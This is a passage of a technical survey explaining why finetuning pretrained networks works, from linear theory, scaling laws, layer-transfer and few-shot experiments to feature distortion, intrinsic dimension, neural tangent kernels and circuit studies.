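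As with linear probing in a diagonal network, the inputs that were important in the source tasks become easier for the target task to use. Du and colleagues proved a similar bound for two-layer ReLU networks that learn the source tasks with weight decay and then retrain only the output layer. Their bound applies to the best solution to the training objective, and the known guarantee for finding that solution may require an exponentially wide network.

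Both analyses freeze the features after pretraining and assume that source and target share them exactly. Tripuraneni and colleagues list finetuning as future work. Wei (2024), in *Towards Understanding Embeddings of Neural Network*, later studied an intermediate step in which a pretrained model trains on several related tasks before the target task. Wei proved that this step lowers the target error if the related tasks are diverse and consistent with the target, and proposed an algorithm for selecting them. Once the selected tasks cover the target, adding others does not extend the coverage.

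### Which classes help with new classes

In image classification, coverage can be studied for classes the network has never seen. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a wide two-layer network after a single gradient step on a classification task to see whether its features group images of unseen classes without further training.

After the step, the features are mainly the sum of a part that comes from the random starting weights and a *spike component*. The spike component depends on a new input x only through its inner products with a few directions β, one for each pair of training classes. With two training classes of equal size, β is half the difference between their average inputs.

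Suppose the training classes have averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so β is (1, 0). Two unseen classes centred on (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have inner products of 0.8 and −0.8 with β, and the spike component places them far apart and keeps each one compact. Two unseen classes centred on (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have an inner product of 0.8, so the spike component treats them alike and only the random features can separate them. Training does not help separate classes whose averages are at right angles to β.

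In this theory, a training class is useful only if it adds a direction along which the new classes differ. Yoo and colleagues tested the idea with ResNets on pictures of cars, birds, household products and clothing, training and testing on different classes. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same class.

Training on the same kind of object as the test images gave the best result in 29 of 32 comparisons. Adding related ImageNet classes to the training set improved the results on cars and birds when training began from random weights. Adding all the ImageNet classes had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones. Results did improve when the researchers raised the share of training classes of the same kind as the test images from 25% to 100% in steps. Because the theory covers one gradient step and the experiments cover full training,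 they agree only on the direction of the effects. Yoo and colleagues also found that the predicted trends broadly held in networks with more layers and more training steps.

### Several pretrained models instead of one

Sometimes the source data are no longer available and only the trained models remain. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* covers this case for m linear models with coefficients θ̂₁ to θ̂ₘ. In its simplest form, the method chooses the target coefficients b that minimise

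‖y − Xb‖² + n₂·α·Σⱼ ‖b − θ̂ⱼ‖².

A sum of squared distances to several points is smallest at their average. The method is therefore L2-SP with the average of the pretrained models as its reference point.

Averaging pretrained models cancels errors that differ between them. Suppose the target coefficients have squared length 1 and each source task differs from the target by a random vector with squared length 0.5. Suppose also that there are 500 inputs, 250 examples per source task and label noise of variance 0.5. According to the paper's condition, one pretrained model then does worse than well-tuned ridge regression on the target data alone, but the average of two does better.

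Averaging can't cancel an error that all the models share. When a source task has fewer examples (n₁) than input features (d), the minimum-norm solution misses the part of the coefficients outside the span of its training examples. On average, this shrinks the coefficients by the factor n₁/d, here 0.5, so the average of the models approaches half of the target coefficients as the number of models m grows. The paper proves that the error then stays above the lowest possible value however many models there are. If every source task has more examples than input features, the error approaches that value.

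Multiplying each model by d/n₁, here 2, undoes the shrinkage. This removes the bias but also doubles the random errors in each model, so it helps only if there are enough models to average those errors out. A necessary condition is m > 1 + d/n₁, or at least four models in the example. If both sources of randomness have variance 0.1 instead of 0.5, the full condition requires five. If the source dataset sizes are unknown, held-out target data can be used to choose the correction factor. More auxiliary examples per task reduce the shrinkage itself, while more models of the same kind reduce only the noise.

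### How the benefit changes with the amount of target data

The linear models in the earlier sections predict that pretraining matters less as the amount of target data grows. For years, the usual practice in computer vision was to pretrain on ImageNet regardless of how much target data was available. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this on COCO, a benchmark for finding and outlining objects in photographs. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted boxes match the true ones.

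| COCO training images | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

The comparison gives pretraining an advantage, because for the smaller datasets He and colleagues tuned the training settings for the pretrained network and then reused them for the network trained from scratch. But that network needed more steps. With all 118,000 images and a typical finetuning schedule, it scored 36.8, against 40.3 with pretraining, and it caught up after training three times as long. Pretraining mainly saved time, and had looked necessary because training schedules were short.

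Pretraining starts to give better results on new images when the training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch eventually fitted the training set as well as the pretrained one, but scored about a third as high on new images. Tuning its settings separately raised its score only to 5.4. The gap therefore came from the two networks finding different solutions that fit the training set.

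The number of images is only a rough measure of the amount of target data. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark with about 15,000 training images, the network trained from scratch scored 77.6, compared with 82.7 for the pretrained one, even after much longer training. He and colleagues suspect that this is because PASCAL VOC has fewer labelled objects per image (2.3, compared with about 7 in COCO) and fewer categories. They also found that pretraining helped least where the score depended on exact positions, which networks do not learn from sorting photographs into categories.

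For language models, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit in units of data. They pretrained transformers of many sizes on ordinary text and finetuned them to predict Python code. For each one they asked how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. This *effective data transferred*, in characters, followed the formula

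D_T = K·D_F^0.18·N^0.38,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for finetuning, N the number of weights and K a constant of about 19,000.

For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was equivalent to training on roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the finetuning set contained. The fitted formula gives about 470, so here it is accurate only to within a factor of about two. Because D_T grows much more slowly than D_F, ten times as much finetuning data cuts this multiplier by a factor of 6.6. In the linear model with 500 inputs and an alignment of 0.8, the multiplier also falls, from 6.4 at 50 target examples to 1.6 at 250.

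Because the exponent for model size (0.38) is about twice the exponent for finetuning data (0.18), making a network ten times larger adds about as much effective data as finetuning it on a hundred times more data. Hernandez and colleagues also found that, with a small, fixed amount of Python, the loss stopped improving as networks trained from scratch grew, but kept improving as pretrained networks grew.

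The content of the auxiliary data also matters. In a second set of experiments, half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python. The constant K rose about elevenfold, the exponent of D_F fell from 0.18 to 0.096, and the exponent of N did not change. The related auxiliary data therefore helped most when target data were scarcest. The formula gives about 11 times as much effective data as pretraining on text alone when there is almost no Python to finetune on, and about 4 times as much at 300,000 characters.

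This holds only when target data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of the amount at which a network of that size has almost stopped improving. With more Python, pretraining did harm. Networks with about a million weights and over 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than pretrained ones. Small pretrained networks did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they could use. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because pretraining seems to have left the weights at values from which training can't easily recover. They did not test whether better training settings would prevent this, and they suggest that large networks might behave differently.

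A later formula separates the effects of pretraining and finetuning data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss after pretraining on p examples and finetuning on f examples as

L = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E.

E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. G is the *transfer gap*, the part of the target task's difficulty that would remain for finetuning even with unlimited pretraining data. Suppose both exponents are 0.3. If the pretraining term is as large as G, doubling the pretraining data lowers the reducible loss by 9%, and doubling the finetuning data lowers it by 19%. If the pretraining term has shrunk to a tenth of G, doubling the pretraining data lowers the reducible loss by less than 2%, while doubling the finetuning data still lowers it by 19%. The transfer gap therefore has the same effect as the k/n₂ term in the theory of shared representations.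 The formula can't describe ossification, though, because in it more pretraining data always lowers the loss.

### What counts as an auxiliary dataset

A *few-shot benchmark* tests how well a classifier learns new categories from a few images. A "5-way 1-shot" test requires it to tell apart five categories given one labelled image of each. In the standard design, the network first trains on a large labelled set of other categories from the same dataset. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, the network pretrains on some characters and is tested on others.

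Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, argue that pretraining on images from the same domain as the target task makes the problem too easy. Someone with only five images of a rare disease is unlikely to have thousands of labelled images of the same kind. They compared in-domain pretraining with pretraining on an entirely different dataset and with no pretraining. The tests covered eight datasets (photographs, handwriting, musical notation and medical scans), three few-shot methods, and 1, 5 or 10 images per category.

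On average, in-domain pretraining raised accuracy by 33.4 percentage points over no pretraining, and pretraining on another dataset raised it by 23.8. The difference was large for specialised datasets such as Greek or Egyptian characters, where in-domain pretraining added 37 to 46 points, but only two or three points for photographs. Both average gains are large partly because a network that starts from random weights and sees five or ten images can hardly learn anything.

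The choice of source dataset mattered a great deal. In the 5-way 1-shot test on Omniglot, in-domain pretraining reached 62.3% accuracy, and the seven other datasets averaged 43.4%. In the 20-way 5-shot test, in-domain pretraining reached 61.7% and the others ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best outside source did better than the same domain. With 20 categories, outside pretraining gave negative transfer on the photograph datasets. The same benchmark can therefore show that pretraining is essential, moderately useful or harmful, depending on the comparison.

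Whether the in-domain design is unrealistic depends on the application. A biologist with thousands of labelled photographs of common birds and five of a rare one has the kind of data that the standard benchmark assumes. The criticism applies when the benchmark's scores are used as evidence for fields that have no such collection.

The experiments also help to separate what the few target images teach from what the network already had. The target images define the new categories, and the network can compare other images with them without changing any weights. They can also serve as training data for adjusting the features. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured the second use on its own, by finetuning on the target images after pretraining:

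| Images per category | Extra accuracy from finetuning, outside pretraining | Extra accuracy from finetuning, in-domain pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | −0.5 points |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |

After in-domain pretraining, the features already suited the task, and finetuning on one image per category made them slightly worse. After out-of-domain pretraining, the features needed more correction, and finetuning on more images allowed larger corrections. Even then, most of the accuracy gained over a network without pretraining came from the auxiliary data.

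Pretraining worked almost as well without labels on the auxiliary data. In one variant, each unlabelled source image formed its own category, and the network learned to match distorted copies of the image with the original. After finetuning on the target images, this gave an average gain of 27.7 points, compared with 28.0 for pretraining with labels. The choice of source dataset mattered more, since the best source beat the worst by 11 points on average.

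Galan-Cuenca and colleagues looked for a way to rank source datasets before pretraining on them. No single measure, such as the number of images per category or the overlap of the source and target datasets in feature space, had a correlation above 0.37 with the gain in accuracy. A combination of measures reached 0.75, and its top-ranked source was typically only 1.4 points worse than the best one. However, they chose the combination by its correlation with gains they had already measured, so it may do less well on a new kind of target.

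### When longer pretraining makes finetuning worse

More auxiliary data usually make a pretrained model better at the auxiliary task, but not necessarily easier to finetune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can lower the performance of language models after finetuning, an effect called *catastrophic overtraining*. It appeared both in instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and in finetuning on images combined with text. The small vision transformer of Nwemadji and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

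The 2025 paper proposes *progressive sensitivity* as the cause, meaning that the same change to the weights damages the model more as pretraining continues. The paper derives this in a linear model that learns its features one after another. A rough calculation that isn't from the paper shows how this can happen in the diagonal linear network.

Suppose an input has the true coefficient s, and a network with matched layers has learned it, so both weights equal √s. Finetuning on something else shifts each weight at random, with standard deviation δ. The expected squared error in the coefficient becomes 2δ²s, apart from a tiny term, because each shift is multiplied by the other weight. If the network had never learned the coefficient, both weights would still be near zero, so the shifts would barely change the coefficient and the error would be about s².

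Learning the feature is therefore worthwhile only if its coefficient s is larger than 2δ². With δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.08. A feature with a coefficient of 1 has an error of 0.08 after the disturbance, compared with 1 if the network had ignored it. A feature with a coefficient of 0.05 has an error of 0.004, compared with 0.0025 if ignored. Training from small weights learns strong features early and weak ones late, so the last stretch of pretraining adds mostly features that increase the error after finetuning. The pretraining loss doesn't reveal this, because it keeps falling throughout.

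In this calculation, the best time to stop pretraining depends on δ, how far finetuning moves the weights. If δ is halved, the threshold falls to a quarter of its value, and features that were too weak to keep become useful. L2-SP should therefore delay the point at which more pretraining starts to hurt. It would also limit what finetuning can learn if the target task needs weights far from the starting point.

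## What finetuning changes inside large pretrained networks

The solvable models describe small networks whose features are known in advance. In a large network, researchers have to infer what finetuning reuses. They freeze some layers, measure how far the weights move, restrict the directions in which the weights can move, or compare the network's internal activity before and after finetuning.

### Which layers transfer

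In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured layer by layer how well learned features transfer to a new task. They split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer image network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, randomly initialized the layers above them, and trained on B. In one version the copied layers stayed frozen, and in the other all layers kept learning. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from the B network.

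When the first two layers of a network trained on task A were copied into a network for task B and frozen, the B network performed almost as well as it did with its own layers. The first layer detects edges and patches of colour, which nearly every network trained on photographs learns to do. Accuracy fell when three or more layers were copied, for two reasons. The first was that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and retraining only the upper layers did not restore this fit. A control experiment isolated this effect by freezing the first four or five layers of the B network and retraining the rest on B, which also lowered accuracy even though the original upper layers had worked with the frozen ones. When six or seven layers were copied, this problem had mostly gone, and accuracy fell because the copied features were specialised to A's categories.

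In linear models of probing, a poor result comes from the fixed features, because the probe always finds the best output weights for them. In a deep network, a poor result with frozen layers can also mean that the layers above them failed to train well.

Similarity between the tasks mattered most in the upper layers. Yosinski and colleagues also split the categories into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. Freezing seven copied layers lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points with this split, compared with 8 points with the random split. Features from the dissimilar half still did better than random filters, which gave near-chance accuracy once three or more layers were random.

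Finetuning all the layers removed the loss, and the finetuned networks beat those trained only on B by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 when at least five layers came from A. Control networks that trained on B twice hardly improved, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. This result is in tension with that of He and colleagues, who found that ImageNet pretraining gave no final advantage on all of COCO. The two experiments differ too much in architecture, task and schedule for either to disprove the other.

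Whether early layers are general depends on the images. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) found that in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the lowest layer was never the most transferable. A likely reason is that cartoons and medical scans differ from photographs in their local patterns, which the lowest layers respond to.

### Staying near the pretrained weights

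Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, asked how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from reusing visual features. They finetuned ImageNet networks on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. They then cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Shuffling blocks of one pixel destroys edges and shapes but leaves the set of pixel values unchanged.

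The relative advantage of pretraining shrank with block size for photographs and clip art, but not for line drawings, so visual features account for much of the advantage on photographs and clip art. Pretrained networks also kept learning at about the same speed at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed down sharply as the blocks got smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data. The experiment doesn't show which property of the weights produces this benefit, though a suitable scale in each layer may be one candidate.

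They also compared the features of different networks on the X-ray task using centred kernel alignment. This measure is 1 when two layers represent a set of images in the same way, up to rotation and scaling, and near 0 when the representations are unrelated.

| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned and its pretrained start | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
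| Two finetuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Finetuned and from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Two finetuned networks resemble each other far more than two networks trained from scratch do, as expected if finetuning reuses pretrained features. Reuse in this network was strong near the input but weak near the output, where the last stage changed almost completely. In that stage, the finetuned network was slightly more similar to a network never trained on ImageNet (0.08) than to its own state before finetuning (0.05).

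The weights tell a similar story. After training on clip art, two finetuned networks were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues then tested the networks on the straight line between two solutions, whose weights are

(1 − λ)·Θ₁ + λ·Θ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1.

Accuracy stayed level across mixtures of two finetuned networks' weights, and some mixtures did slightly better than either network. Between two networks trained from scratch, accuracy collapsed, even when both started from the same random weights. Finetuned solutions therefore lie in one *basin*, a connected region of weight space with low error throughout. Closeness alone doesn't explain this, because on the X-rays the distance was 200 between the finetuned networks and 255 between those trained from scratch, but only the second pair had a barrier between them.

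Later work has mostly confirmed this finding and narrowed its conditions. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-error straight lines typically connect two networks if they shared the early part of their training or if the units of one have been reordered to match the other. Finetuned networks that start from the same pretrained network meet the first condition, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this shared start the most important factor for language models. People use this property to combine finetuned models by averaging their weights, though *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that averaging arbitrary finetuned models is not guaranteed to be safe.

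Studies disagree about what longer pretraining does to the basin. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the basin widens steadily, and suggests that extra pretraining could make a model more robust to finetuning. The work on catastrophic overtraining found instead that the same change in the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. The two may be measuring different things, since a basin's width under random noise need not match its width in the direction finetuning moves the weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* also found that models forgot more when the finetuning data differed more from the pretraining data, although models that tolerated random noise better forgot less on every dataset tested.

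### How finetuning can distort good features

A network that keeps its pretrained features could still use them badly. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied finetuning when the test inputs differ from the target examples, as when a network learns from sketches and has to classify paintings.

Their model is a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v·(Bx), where B computes the pretrained features and v is a new output layer that starts at random or at zero. The target examples span only some of the input directions, and as in the single-layer case, gradient descent changes B only within that span. But it also changes v, which multiplies every feature, including what B computes for directions outside the span.

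The smallest case has two inputs and one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Suppose the true function equals this feature and every target example has x₂ = 0. The input (1, 0) then has the label 0.6.

- Linear probing keeps B = (0.6, 0.8) and needs v × 0.6 = 0.6. It finds v = 1, which is correct for every input.
- Finetuning from v = 0 raises both v and the first entry of B. Gradient flow keeps the difference of their squares fixed, so training stops at v = 0.67 and B = (0.90, 0.8). The product for the first input is 0.6, as required, but the coefficient on x₂ is 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.53 instead of 0.8.

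The finetuned network fits the target examples perfectly but is wrong wherever x₂ matters. Part of the fitting happened in B, so v stopped changing too early. The pretrained feature still helps, since training from scratch with tiny weights would give x₂ a coefficient of almost zero, but it helps less than it could.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the features are good and the new output layer starts far from the right one, finetuning's error on inputs outside the span never falls below a certain positive value during training. In the example, with shifted inputs that vary equally in both directions, their bound puts the root-mean-square error at 0.2 or more throughout training, and the final error is 0.27. Stopping early doesn't help, because v is even further from 1 earlier in training. As the pretrained features approach the correct ones, the probe's error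 on shifted inputs becomes negligible compared with finetuning's. On inputs like the target examples, finetuning does better when the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them and the probe can't.

Resetting the output layer made nested feature selection possible in the diagonal network, but in Kumar and colleagues' model it causes the distortion.

### Probing before finetuning

The remedy is *probe-then-finetune*, which first trains only the output layer to suit the features, then trains everything. In the example, the probe gives v = 1 and zero error, so finetuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' proof that the method avoids the extra error covers only perfect features, where a probe alone would have been enough. The evidence for imperfect features comes from their experiments with ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer.

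The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | Finetuning | Linear probing | Probe, then finetune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training, average of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of ten datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
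| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a near copy of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing beat full finetuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the training data closely. Three datasets, with gaps of 18 to 24 points each, account for most of the 7-point average gap. On the other seven, the probe's advantage averaged only about 1 point. Probe-then-finetune was best or nearly best throughout. The one clear exception was new satellite images of North America, where it reached 51.8%, against 56.5% for plain finetuning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were poor for satellite images.

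Choosing finetuning's stopping time and learning rate on the shifted test data raised its average accuracy only to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% of a probe tuned the same way. Finetuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a larger change for ordinary images, but the difference is small, and the features don't divide cleanly into those that change and those that don't, as they do in the linear model. Training the probe before finetuning reduced both changes to about 0.001, which supports the remedy more strongly than the details of the theory.

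Probing first can also give finetuning a bad starting point if the target needs a feature that the network lacks. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analysed a target that is the sum of m + 1 orthogonal ReLU features, of which pretraining has learned m. The correct output weights are all 1, but probing compensates for the missing feature by raising each learned feature's weight to 1 + 1/(m + π − 1) when the data are plentiful, or 1.08 with ten learned features. Finetuning then starts from output weights that are all too large, and in their simulation probe-then-finetune did not reach zero test error.

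### How few directions finetuning needs

Language models raise the small-sample question in an extreme form, because people finetune hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples. One explanation is that finetuning uses only a tiny part of this freedom. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much by replacing the D weights with d adjustable numbers z:

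θ = θ₀ + P(z).

Here θ₀ holds the pretrained weights and P is a fixed random map from d numbers to D numbers. Training adjusts only z, so the weights can move only in d random directions. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full finetuning. If full finetuning reaches 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%.

The table shows results for a version that also learns how far each layer moves. The two tasks are recognising paraphrases, with about 3,700 training examples, and recognising duplicate questions, with about 363,000.

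| Pretrained model | Paraphrases | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Adjusting 207 numbers in RoBERTa-Large is far too little to fit arbitrary labels on 3,700 examples, so something about the pretrained weights must let finetuning find a good solution along almost any small set of random directions. When Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured six tasks every 10,000 steps, the intrinsic dimension of each task kept falling, although pretraining never used the tasks' labels. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

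For a model trained in this way on n examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues bound the error on new data by the training error plus a term of order √(d/n). For the paraphrases and RoBERTa-Large, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. With a hundred million weights in place of d, the term would exceed 160 and the bound would be uninformative. The bound doesn't cover ordinary finetuning, which can move in all D directions and may not stay near a small subspace. The 90% bar is also lenient. If full finetuning reaches 85% accuracy on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%, the bar is 76.5%, which is about three quarters of the improvement over guessing.

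Low-rank adaptation relies on a similar idea. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses such corrections to measure intrinsic dimension, and reports that it falls when a model learns from effective step-by-step solutions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by updating 13 parameters. It argues that pretraining leaves a model's weights surrounded by many good solutions for different tasks, so random changes to the weights easily reach one.

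When finetuning trains only a few numbers, the result depends heavily on which ones. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) compared low-rank corrections with training a handful of individual weights in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights. Low-rank corrections worked, while training individual weights at random positions did worse. Training the few unusually large weights on which the model depends reduced its performance to chance. In expectation, 8,192 individual weights cover only about 0.0006% of the subspace in which finetuning takes place.

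Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it correct ones, seems to leave a different pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it changes few weights, but these changes have on average over 99% of the highest possible rank. Training only the changed subnetwork, with the rest frozen, reached nearly the same loss. A full training run had already identified this subnetwork, which may be why it worked when one chosen in advance failed. A few directions could still account for most of the change, since rank counts every direction, however weak. But the high rank does mean that the success of low-rank methods can't show how unrestricted training changes a network.

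### Finetuning as regression on fixed gradients

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether finetuning a language model is lazy training around the pretrained weights. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output for input x, which lists how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. If the weights move only a little, then

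f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀).

This is a linear model with the gradient as its input and the change in the weights as its coefficients. As with a single layer, finetuning therefore ends at the fitting solution with the smallest change in the weights. Training becomes regression with the *neural tangent kernel*,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

which measures how similarly two inputs affect the weights. With 32 examples the change has at most 32 dimensions, however many weights there are. It will generalise if new inputs have gradients similar to those of training examples with the same label, and that similarity comes from pretraining.

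Malladi and colleagues also proved that finetuning becomes lazy if wider pretrained networks solve the target task increasingly well before any finetuning. As width grows, the error signal at the start then tends to zero, so the weights barely need to move. This condition is plausible only if the task resembles pretraining, so they turned each task into filling in a blank. For a film review, for example, they added "It was" and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

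They ran the test on RoBERTa-base with 14 language tasks, taking 16 or 64 examples per category and five random samples of each size. The kernel reached at least 90% of finetuning's score on 12 of the tasks, and on 8 the training itself also looked lazy. These are test accuracies with 64 examples per category:

| Task | Finetuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
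| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The prompt affected how closely the kernel matched finetuning, as the theory predicts. On tasks where the gap between them was 3 points with a fill-in prompt, it grew to as much as 16 points when a new output layer replaced the prompt. Malladi and colleagues also attribute the failures to poor prompts, since the one for question types was only a colon.

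Other results fit the kernel description less well. On two of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel did badly even though the pretrained model was much better than chance. The kernel could often solve two similar tasks on which the model started near chance. The criteria for lazy training were also loose, since a linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from finetuning. Nonlinear changes could account for the other half.

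The kernel view offers a simple explanation of why low-rank adaptation works. The correction to the weights starts as the product of a random matrix and a zero matrix, so its gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections to enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products, so low-rank adaptation has nearly the same kernel as full finetuning and gives nearly the same result. The same reasoning applies to the random directions used by Aghajanyan and colleagues. In both cases, it holds only when full finetuning is already lazy.

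Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that finetuning need not be lazy, and add the L2-SP penalty, with strength λ, to make it so. Their bound on how far the weights move is proportional to the training time t without the penalty, which replaces t with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, a quantity that never exceeds 1/λ. A very strong penalty makes the network easier to analyse but worse at the task. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linear approximation still grows with t, so it is most informative for short runs. In their experiments, the kernel's spectrum, computed before training, correlated strongly with how well low-rank adaptation worked. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also supports a theory that assumes lazy behaviour by reporting a check for it on LLaMA-3-8B, a far larger model than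 RoBERTa-base.

### Circuits before and after finetuning

Finetuning a lazy network leaves its features unchanged, so studies that look inside a network can test more directly whether finetuning is lazy. A *circuit* is the set of components and connections in a network that carry out one computation. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the original circuit is known exactly. The finetuning data contained a misleading cue that agreed with the label. The network learned what the study calls a *wrapper*, a small addition on top of the old computation. The wrapper was located in a few weights, and removing them restored the old ability.

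Tracr's networks are tiny and artificial. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined language models that keep track of which object is where in a short text. The base model's circuit for this task remained in three finetuned versions, and its parts did the same jobs. To find what had improved, researchers copied internal activity from a finetuned model into the base model and checked where performance rose. The finetuned models used the same mechanism with additional components. This is strong evidence for reuse on one task, but the base model could already do that task, so it already had a circuit to reuse.

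*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits during finetuning on mathematical tasks and found that the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. The changes became smaller as training went on. This result lies between the two accounts, because finetuning combines existing components in new ways. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) similarly summarises the wider literature as showing that finetuning mainly adjusts existing abilities, mostly in the upper layers, and leaves the weights close to their starting values.

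This would mean that the few examples only have to determine which existing parts of the network to strengthen or connect, much as the diagonal network chooses among its inputs. No circuit study has measured how many examples this choice requires, so the connection to the theoretical sample counts remains an analogy.

### Where new features appear

Pretraining cannot supply every feature, and Boursier and Flammarion show theoretically how finetuning can add one without disturbing the others. Their network has one neuron for each of the m inherited features and a spare neuron whose input weight vector has a very small length α. The output weights train much faster than the hidden weights, so they stay optimal for the current hidden weights. Each hidden neuron's length then stays constant, and its direction turns at a rate proportional to 1/length². If the inherited neurons have length 1 and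 α is 0.01, the spare neuron turns 10,000 times as fast, other things equal, so it finds the missing direction before the others have moved noticeably.

Small starting weights delay a new feature in the diagonal network, but here they speed it up because the fast output layer makes up for the neuron's small size. The number of target examples needed is proportional to the input dimension d and does not depend on m, whereas learning from scratch takes more examples as the number of features grows. The theorem covers one new feature, orthogonal to the old ones, in the limit of very small α. Practitioners already use a weaker form of the idea when they give the output layer a higher learning rate.

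In language models, the best evidence for larger changes comes from training on multi-step reasoning. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compared base models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with versions finetuned for reasoning. It described the internal activity during a chain of reasoning as switching between a few states, each with its own dynamics. The finetuned models switched between states in more clearly differentiated patterns, which the study interprets as a global reorganisation. But transplanting those dynamics into the base models improved their performance on hard problems, so the base models could already make use of them. This is compatible with the conclusion of *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) that finetuning repurposes representations the base model already has. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General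 LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by contrast, cites analyses in which finetuning created new directions for reasoning-related features.

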